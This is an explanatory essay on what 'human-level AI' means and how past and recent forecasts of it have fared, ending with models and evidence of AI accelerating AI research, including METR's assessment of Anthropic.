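The proof adapts Turing's work on the halting problem. Suppose a system called A examines computer programs and reports whether they always finish. Somebody writes a program, G, that asks A about G itself. If A answers that G finishes, G runs forever. If A gives any other answer, including "don't know", G stops at once. The argument then runs as follows:

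1. If A said that G finishes, G would run forever and A would be wrong.
2. A is accurate, so it never says this.
3. G therefore always stops at once.

Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps to prove that G finishes, but A can never give that answer, so people can solve a problem that A can't. This simple version assumes that A always produces an answer and gives the same one each time. The full proof drops both assumptions by having the program check a written record of A's reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan also extend the result to planning and to systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

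The mathematics is sound, but the definition of human-level reasoning is very demanding. A system fails to meet it if some person can provably solve even one problem that the system never can, however artificial the problem. A machine could therefore outdo every living mathematician at everything else and still fail.

People fail a similar test. Imagine that Bea never makes a mistake, and we ask her, "Is it true that you won't answer yes to this question?" If she answers yes, she is wrong. If she answers no, she is also wrong, because she didn't answer yes. She can only stay silent, and then everyone who trusts her knows that the correct answer was yes. It would be odd to conclude from this that Bea reasons below the human level.

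The onlookers can answer because the question isn't about them, not because they have deeper insight than Bea. In the same way, a second AI system that trusted A could work out that G finishes, although somebody could then write a similar program about the second system. The obstacle arises when a system judges itself, and it doesn't distinguish machines from people. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the claim by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can see truths no machine could. They also accept that looser versions of the three properties might be compatible.

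The theorem also doesn't count against Astra or Fable, since both make mistakes and so lack the first property. It matters more to anyone hoping to build a perfectly reliable checker of other programs, because the checker would sometimes have to answer "don't know" about a program that its users could prove safe.

### Facts and words

If the two sides in one of these disputes would still disagree after seeing the results of every test they could think of, they are disagreeing about what "human-level intelligence" means or which abilities ought to matter.

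| Dispute | Mainly about | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can models solve problems unlike those in their training? | Facts | New problems; in mathematics, the answer is yes |
| Can a model learn a job over months as well as a new employee can? | Facts | Giving both the same job |
| Does Astra outperform people at most valuable work? | Facts, once "most" and "work" are clear | Trials across many occupations |
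| Does general intelligence require a body? | Words | Agreeing on which tasks count |
| Would a giant look-up table be intelligent? | Words | No experiment |
| Has AGI arrived? | Words, until the speaker gives a definition | A definition, followed by tests |

More evidence may never produce a single answer. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that all minds can be ranked on a single scale. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply to the Nature article, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities". If these views are right, a machine can be better than humans in some respects and worse in others without having an overall level of intelligence.

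The best models of late 2026 probably do better at most thinking tasks than an ordinary adult with an hour and a computer, but they still fall short of skilled people at much of their paid work.

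## When was human-level AI expected, and how good were the forecasts?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Machines still can't do that as of December 2026. Yet most people who made forecasts about AI in 2024 and 2025 expected it to improve more slowly than it has.

### Predictions by individual researchers

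Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a machine would play his imitation game well enough to fool an average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes. He based the date on an estimate that the program would fill about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes, and that 60 programmers each writing a thousand digits a day could finish it in 50 years.

Ordinary computers had that much storage by 2000, but no program could pass Turing's test. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges at an event in London. GPT-4.5 did far better in 2025. Turing's date was therefore 14 to 25 years too early, depending on how strict the test is.

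Simon's forecast was less accurate. In 1957 he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

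Their confidence came from early successes. Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. Newell and Simon believed that people solve problems much as the program did, by using rules of thumb to search through possibilities. If a machine could already do logic, which educated people find hard, things people find easy, such as seeing and conversing, seemed to need only more rules and a faster computer. But seeing and conversing turned out to be harder for machines than logic, and on larger problems the number of possibilities grew too quickly for any computer to search.

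Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to match the human brain. In 1998 Moravec started from the retina, which he thought did about as much processing as a computer running a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina, so he estimated that the brain's power was roughly 100 trillion instructions a second. He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

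In 1999 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 20,000 trillion calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that figure by about 2020 and a machine to pass a demanding version of Turing's test by 2029.

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times Moravec's, but a factor of 200 is less than eight doublings. If computers double in speed every 18 months, the difference moves the forecast date by only 11 or 12 years. Forecasts based on computing power are therefore fairly insensitive to errors about the brain. By 2022 a $1,600 graphics card could do about 80 trillion simple calculations a second, which was close to Moravec's figure but only 1/250 of Kurzweil's.

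Both men's dates look much better today than Simon's or Minsky's, but neither calculation included the computing needed to *train* a machine, which has turned out to matter a great deal. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the computing needed for training and got a median date of about 2050 for AI that could transform the economy. Two years later she moved it to about 2040.

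### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known surveys ask researchers when they expect high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI research venues. Grace and colleagues had asked nearly the same questions in 2022, and an earlier team had asked them in 2016.

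| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines being able to do every task barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. The release of ChatGPT between the last two surveys is probably the main reason. The 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027.

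In every survey, the forecasts for all tasks and for all occupations were more than 60 years apart, even though both questions told people to consider what was feasible and ignore how quickly employers would adopt it. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that respondents gave a date for all occupations only after considering truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and naming a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not.

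Even a small change in the question format had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and their combined answer was 2040, 17 years away. The other half gave the probability for fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and their combined answers implied a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

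Researchers also have to convert the answers into a single date. Each person gives three points, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must use judgement to choose a curve to fit through those points and a way to combine everyone's curves. For example, averaging the probabilities for each year can give a different date from taking the middle person's answer.

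Individual opinions weren't stable either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that included some of the people surveyed in 2016. As a group, they had moved their forecast for human-level AI from 2062 to 2076, while researchers answering for the first time said 2060.

The surveys' forecasts of human-level AI can't be checked yet, but some of their other predictions have already failed badly. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and proved the Riemann hypothesis two months later. The researchers' median was about 28 years too late on the part of human ability they could most easily have tested, so they are a poor authority for the forecast of human-level AI by 2047.

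In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Progress since then doesn't clearly refute this view, because "current approaches" is vague. A respondent who took it to mean next-word prediction could say that reinforcement learning and agents were new approaches. The result also doesn't show when respondents expected AGI, since they may have expected somebody to find a better approach soon.

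People who bet on when human-level AI will arrive, or who estimate the date from computing power, have generally given earlier dates than researchers. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power were in the 2030s at the start of 2026.

### Turning a trend into a date

Many recent forecasts start from the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every T months, the number of months until it reaches a target is:

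$$t = T \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target horizon}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

Suppose the horizon was 40 hours when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, and that human-level AI needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to grow 50-fold, which takes about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). That would take 20 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or just over three years at a doubling time of seven months, roughly the average since 2019.

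| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (160 hours) | 2 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | May 2028 | December 2029 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 11 | December 2029 | January 2033 |

Forecasters can agree on when human-level AI will arrive but disagree about how fast the length of tasks AI can complete will double, and how long a task AI must complete to count as human-level. One who expects fast doubling but requires a career's worth of work can arrive at the same date as one who expects slow doubling but requires only a year's worth.

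The doubling time has kept shrinking. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Forecasters have only a few models a year from which to judge whether the latest figure reflects a lasting change or chance.

Choosing the target is an even bigger problem, because nobody knows which horizon amounts to human level. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this a huge weakness of the method, even for the narrower question of when AI could replace software engineers. They aren't sure that any finite horizon would be enough.

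Cotra, who now works at METR, suggests the target might be lower than it looks because a year-long project is usually a collection of shorter jobs, whereas an hour of debugging is nearly impossible to split among several people. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a large project and divide it among the others. She thinks this probably won't work fully, since people on a big project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing six months of work cleanly might take two months.

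The starting point also depends on which tasks are measured. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon will reach years or even decades on fairly hard software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. A forecaster who used those tasks would expect AI to meet the table's one-year target by then, at least 17 months sooner than one who used METR's tasks. Using Naam's figures for real work inside AI companies would make the dates later.

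### AI 2027 and the model that followed it

A scenario describes a chain of events in which each leads to the next, so readers can check each step. The most influential is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the story, AI agents become good enough by early 2027 to take over programming at a leading company. They then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives by the end of the year.

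Many readers thought AI 2027 predicted that human-level AI would probably arrive by 2027. That year was closer to the single most likely date. Human-level AI could arrive much further after 2027 than before it, so the median, the date with a 50% chance on either side, was later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario has AI go from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

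Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, pointed out that the 65% average came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The authors themselves estimated that the speed-up AI was giving researchers had reached only 17% of the predicted level, a serious shortfall because the scenario's plot depends on it. One of them replied that AI companies' revenue had by then exceeded the scenario's prediction. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, though customers pay for many things besides research.

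Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has replaced the story with a mathematical model, which it updates every few months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that codes well enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

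*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) contained the largest change in the forecasts. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

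They used several methods to get these dates. Extending recent trends put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also ran their model many times and kept only the runs that matched their reading of METR's estimate, in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the speed-up to be only 1.2 in May 2026.

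The forecasters deserve credit for showing how their old model failed. Even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. That low probability is also a reason for caution about the February date, which comes from the few runs that happened to match the unexpected speed-up. Most of the other methods use the same recent evidence of acceleration, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR itself would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

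Others also changed their forecasts. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* on experts who thought superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027.

### How recent forecasts scored

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Many came from LEAP, a panel that tracks forecasts by AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*).

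| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026; 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July, by Todd's count |
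| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment (most forecasters) | Not yet | Not yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and Todd found that what they promised within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

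One of the boldest company forecasts, Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, has not yet reached its deadline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the term to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged the forecast unlikely to come true. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes the forecast look more plausible in mathematics, but the weak research judgement of current models suggests that AI will reach this level later than predicted in most other fields.

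Cotra's forecast for 2026 is a well-documented miss. In January 2026 the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised that to 24 because progress might have sped up. She put the chance of more than about 40 hours at only one in five. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. By March she was guessing that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by December.

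METR's estimate of about 40 hours, or one work week, for models including Astra already matches the top of her original range. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, 40 hours in September would become about 85 by the end of December. Her first guess was clearly too low, and her second may be slightly high, though the measurements are too rough to distinguish 85 hours from 100.

Todd and Cotra made the same main mistake. Progress had sped up in 2024, and neither knew whether this would last, so they made forecasts between the old trend and the new one. That was sensible given the thin evidence, but the faster trend continued.

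Todd also admits to thinking linearly. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 12% two years later, while doubling the score every six months gives 64%. When scores are still very low, doubling is often more accurate.

### Why early forecasters were too fast and recent ones too slow

Simon and Minsky based their forecasts on a few impressive programs and a theory that the rest of intelligence worked the same way. They had no trend to extend, and nobody had yet measured the size of the problem. By Moravec's estimate, their computers were around 100 million times too slow to match a brain, so even a perfect theory might not have helped them.

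Recent forecasters had years of data on computing power and test scores, but many didn't fully trust it. The field's history of broken promises gave them good reason to discount exciting claims, and overestimating progress is usually more embarrassing than underestimating it. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict AI's breakthroughs in mathematics, a forecast Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

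The two groups were also answering different questions. Simon predicted when machines would do any work a person can do, while Todd predicted scores on a programming test. Machines can pass tests sooner than forecast and still take over jobs later than forecast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better within five years. Programs came to match radiologists at spotting many specific problems, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who also perform procedures, advise other doctors and handle cases that no program has learned to handle.

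### Why success on benchmarks doesn't settle the date

The forecasts Todd scored are only partly independent of each other. Better models raised nearly all of the numbers at once, so anyone who underestimated the models was bound to get several forecasts wrong. The forecasts also cover only eighteen months of unusually fast progress, which is a short record for judging who will be right about 2030.

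A machine reaches human level only when its weakest necessary ability does. Suppose that human-level AI required ten abilities, and that nine arrived in 2027 and the tenth in 2040. A forecaster could date the first nine correctly and still be 13 years early by assuming the tenth would arrive with them. Most benchmarks measure abilities that are easy to test, which are also the easiest for developers to train. Forecasters have no comparable trend to extrapolate for abilities such as learning a job over several months or knowing which research idea is worth pursuing.

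For this reason, I trust any date for human-level AI less than a date for machines that can do almost any well-specified software task, which seems likely within a year or two. The survey median of 2047 now looks too late for thinking tasks, but nobody has a good way to estimate by how much.

People who expect human-level AI in 2027 or 2028 think AI systems that are excellent at programming and experiments will quickly find out how to fix their own weakest abilities. If so, the tenth ability could arrive months after the ninth, and the lack of a past trend for it would matter very little.

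## Would AI stop at human level or soon move far past it?

The idea that AI could overcome its own weaknesses by doing AI research is old. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

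### Good's argument and later versions of it

Good's argument has three stated steps and relies on a fourth:

1. People build a machine that far surpasses any human at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than people can.
4. That machine can design a better one again, and so on, without the improvements becoming too small.

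Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good left the repetition implicit. This step is the easiest to doubt. Suppose the first machine improves on its predecessor by 10 points on some scale of ability, the next by 5, the next by 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but none gets more than 20 points above the starting level. Good also started from a machine far above human level, so his argument doesn't explain how AI would get there from human level.

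The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill both gaps in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguished AI (at human level), AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent human) and AI++ (as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse). His step from AI to AI+ assumes that the method that produces AI is "extendible", meaning that people can keep improving it. Engineers can improve a neural network, for example, by giving it more data, more computing power or a better training algorithm. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't simply adjust the process to get a cleverer child.

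To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers assumed that a more intelligent system would be at least proportionally better at designing intelligent systems. If a 10% improvement in intelligence always led to a successor at least 10% better again, the improvements would never shrink as they do in the 10, 5, 2.5 example. He also allowed for "defeaters", such as a war or a decision not to build the machines. His argument is more careful than Good's, but it still depends on the assumption of proportional improvement, which is an empirical claim about research.

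Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, paid more attention to speed. He treated the rate of improvement as the effort going into a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from people, but after a point he called the crossover, the system's improvement comes mostly from its own work. Progress could then speed up sharply, since every improvement would add to the effort, unless further improvements became harder just as quickly.

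A jagged system could reach the crossover before it was human-level in general.

### What machines gain from being software

An AI system that was exactly as good as a human researcher would still have several advantages, including how quickly it could be copied. Training a human researcher takes more than 20 years, and a second takes just as long. A developer can copy a trained model in minutes and run as many copies as its chips allow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's, one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper, as did staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

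Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that copies of an AI can also work around the clock and much faster than people. Speed helps more than numbers when each step depends on the last. If nobody can start the second half of a proof before seeing the first, a researcher who thinks ten times as fast can finish it in a tenth of the time, but ten researchers working at normal speed can't.

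Copies of an AI can also share what they learn. When a surgeon learns to avoid a mistake, other surgeons still have to read about it or make it themselves. If a developer trains a new version of a model on the records of thousands of agents' work, every copy of that version can benefit from what any of those agents learned. At present, AI systems share learning mainly through this kind of training.

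A million copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, so they may all overlook a flaw in an experiment that human researchers, with their different educations, might catch. "Millions of researchers" therefore probably overstates how much good research the copies would do, though even a small fraction of that number would be far more researchers than any company has now.

These advantages are a good reason to think that AI might be more capable than human society even if each system only matched an individual person. A company with a million AI systems, each as capable as a human researcher, could do things no human organisation can.

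### A simple model of the feedback

The simplest model of an intelligence explosion assumes that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips doesn't grow. It concerns software efficiency, meaning how much AI work those chips can do. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability.

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. If r is 2, doubling total effort quadruples efficiency. If r is 0.5, total effort has to quadruple to double efficiency.

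More generally, each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, because ideas get harder to find. But twice as many AI researchers are now available to do it. Dividing the extra researchers by the extra work shows how the rate of growth changes with each doubling:

$$\text{growth rate multiplier} = \frac{2}{2^{1/r}} = 2^{\,1 - 1/r}$$

If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, but the workforce is twice as large, so the doubling takes only 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, so it takes twice as long even with twice the workforce. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

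| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of first four doublings (months) | Time until software is about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | 3 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 6, 12, 24, 48 | 510 years |

When r is 2, an infinite series of doublings would take only about 20 months. Taken literally, the model implies that the software would be infinitely efficient by then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would really happen. Something would intervene first, such as a physical limit on how little computing a thought requires. But the model could still describe the period before that limit, when software could become thousands of times more efficient.

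The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an even faster series in 1985. If AI did the research needed to double computer speeds and the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, then six months, and the series would end after four years. He assumed that each doubling would take the same amount of work, but chip makers have needed more and more researchers to keep computers improving.

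Ord shows that most models understate the importance of the feedback loop's length. AI improves in steps, because someone, or some system, has to design each new version, train it and put it to work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only so many generations fit in a year and each adds a finite amount, so ability can't become infinite by any date. It can still grow faster than exponentially, because each generation may bring a bigger improvement than the last.

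Chan, Winter and colleagues note that leading training runs can take three months or more. In the model with r at 2, after about 13 months each doubling takes less than three months. Growth could then keep the model's pace only if each new AI model brought more than one doubling, or if developers found ways to improve an AI model without retraining it from scratch.

The model also measures the quantity of AI work, not its quality. A thousandfold increase in efficiency means a thousand times as many researchers, all at the same level of ability. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and says we still lack a model of an intelligence explosion. He regards the efficiency model as something like a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. That seems right, and a large enough workforce would probably get AI past the human level, but the model doesn't show how far.

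### Has AI started to speed up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks examining research between August and October 2026. As Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they reviewed the performance of released and unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

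METR based its estimate on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and using models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have underrated Anthropic's older models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

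METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

That guess is the most important number in the assessment and the hardest to check. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep rival developers from using its secrets to speed up their own work. That is plausible, since a method that doubles the pace of progress would be very valuable to a competitor. But readers can't see the redacted evidence and have to trust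 METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Progress can also speed up without AI systems doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability. The cause seemed to be the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores improved two to three times as fast as those of other models. The three measures that sped up concentrated on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

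Some of what METR saw could be another effect of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could suggest a single jump in ability around Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Those scores do make a continuing acceleration more likely, but the acceleration has lasted only about a year.

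Judging roughly from METR's figures and findings, Anthropic has probably not reached the crossover. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in the rate of progress from 1 to 1.9, progress without AI would run at about 1.2 times the old rate, or roughly two-fifths slower than now. Without the human researchers, it would probably almost stop, since METR found, according to Bot Mutiny, that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers did, however, describe "signs of life" in such work.

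### Experiments and company figures

A randomised experiment isolates AI's effect better, because it doesn't depend on untangling a company's records. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to reduce the running time of a program that fine-tunes a model. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

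The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. The task was also ideal for AI, because timing a program shows whether it runs faster, and nobody had to decide whether speeding it up was a good use of a day. Still, a 1.8-fold improvement from one model to its successor is large.

In early 2025, by contrast, AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% *slower* in a METR trial, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The team tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but a growing number of programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of the work without AI. As a result, researchers may never again get a clean comparison with unaided work. The programmers who depend on AI most were the most likely to be missing, which probably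 made the tools look less useful than they were.

Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that AI leads. It put this at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the measure as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its own successors. "Leads" means that the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how the company calculated the figure:

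1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into 378 detailed categories.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task.
4. A separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had automated it.

AI did none of the tasks entirely by itself, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of them. The main weakness is that Anthropic's own model did the rating, and models tend to overrate their own work. The percentage also isn't weighted by importance. Choosing which model to train next might be one task among thousands, yet it could matter more than a month of debugging.

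Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation of these figures, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Six months of data is weak evidence for this. AI presumably took over the easiest tasks first, and we can't tell from the trend how hard the last few will be.

### How much faster are the researchers?

A company can make its researchers much faster without its models improving much faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers to double the company's overall progress. She had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted parts. Her reasoning goes like this:

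1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If only software speeds up, it has to improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Better software requires both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the company can't run more experiments, the work has to speed up by the square of that number, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to grow just to maintain the new pace. By now it might be about ten times.

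A tenfold speed-up is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported informally. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and Cotra admits the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, reached a lower figure by a different method. Anthropic's code output had risen about eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. If researchers had spent half their time coding, and coding and their other work can partly substitute for each other, their total output would be multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Some of his colleagues disagree with the assumptions. One reader commented that his team could now test product ideas much faster but found good ones about as often as before.

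If Cotra is right, researchers working ten times as fast make progress only twice as fast, so most of the gain is already being lost. She still expects the speed-up to compound, because better models will help researchers even more. Both could be true, since the feedback is real but has to overcome strong resistance.

### Will better software keep producing better software?

The feedback accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for three areas of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in this range and nothing else got in the way, fully automated research would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

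In the simple model, the time needed for a tenfold speed-up depends heavily on r. It takes about seven doublings of efficiency if r is 1.9, but about 20 if r is 1.2. If the first doubling takes six months, the total is 19 months in the first case and four years in the second. The estimates of r also come from limited data on a period when people did the research, and r could fall as the easy ideas run out. Agriculture, drug development and computer hardware have all needed many more researchers just to keep advancing at the same rate.

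Computing power for experiments could be an even bigger obstacle. Researchers have to train models to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips. If experiments and thinking matter equally, as Cotra supposes, doubling the thinking with a fixed amount of experimental computing multiplies research effort by only 1.41. The model then predicts acceleration only if r is above 2, and none of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates is that high.

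However, better software might also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If ideas that work in tiny models reliably work in huge ones, researchers can test thousands of them on the chips they already have. But some ideas may fail only at full size. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that a software-driven explosion appears impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has good data on whether they do. This is probably the most important unanswered question about the speed of an explosion, and AI companies could do the most to answer it.

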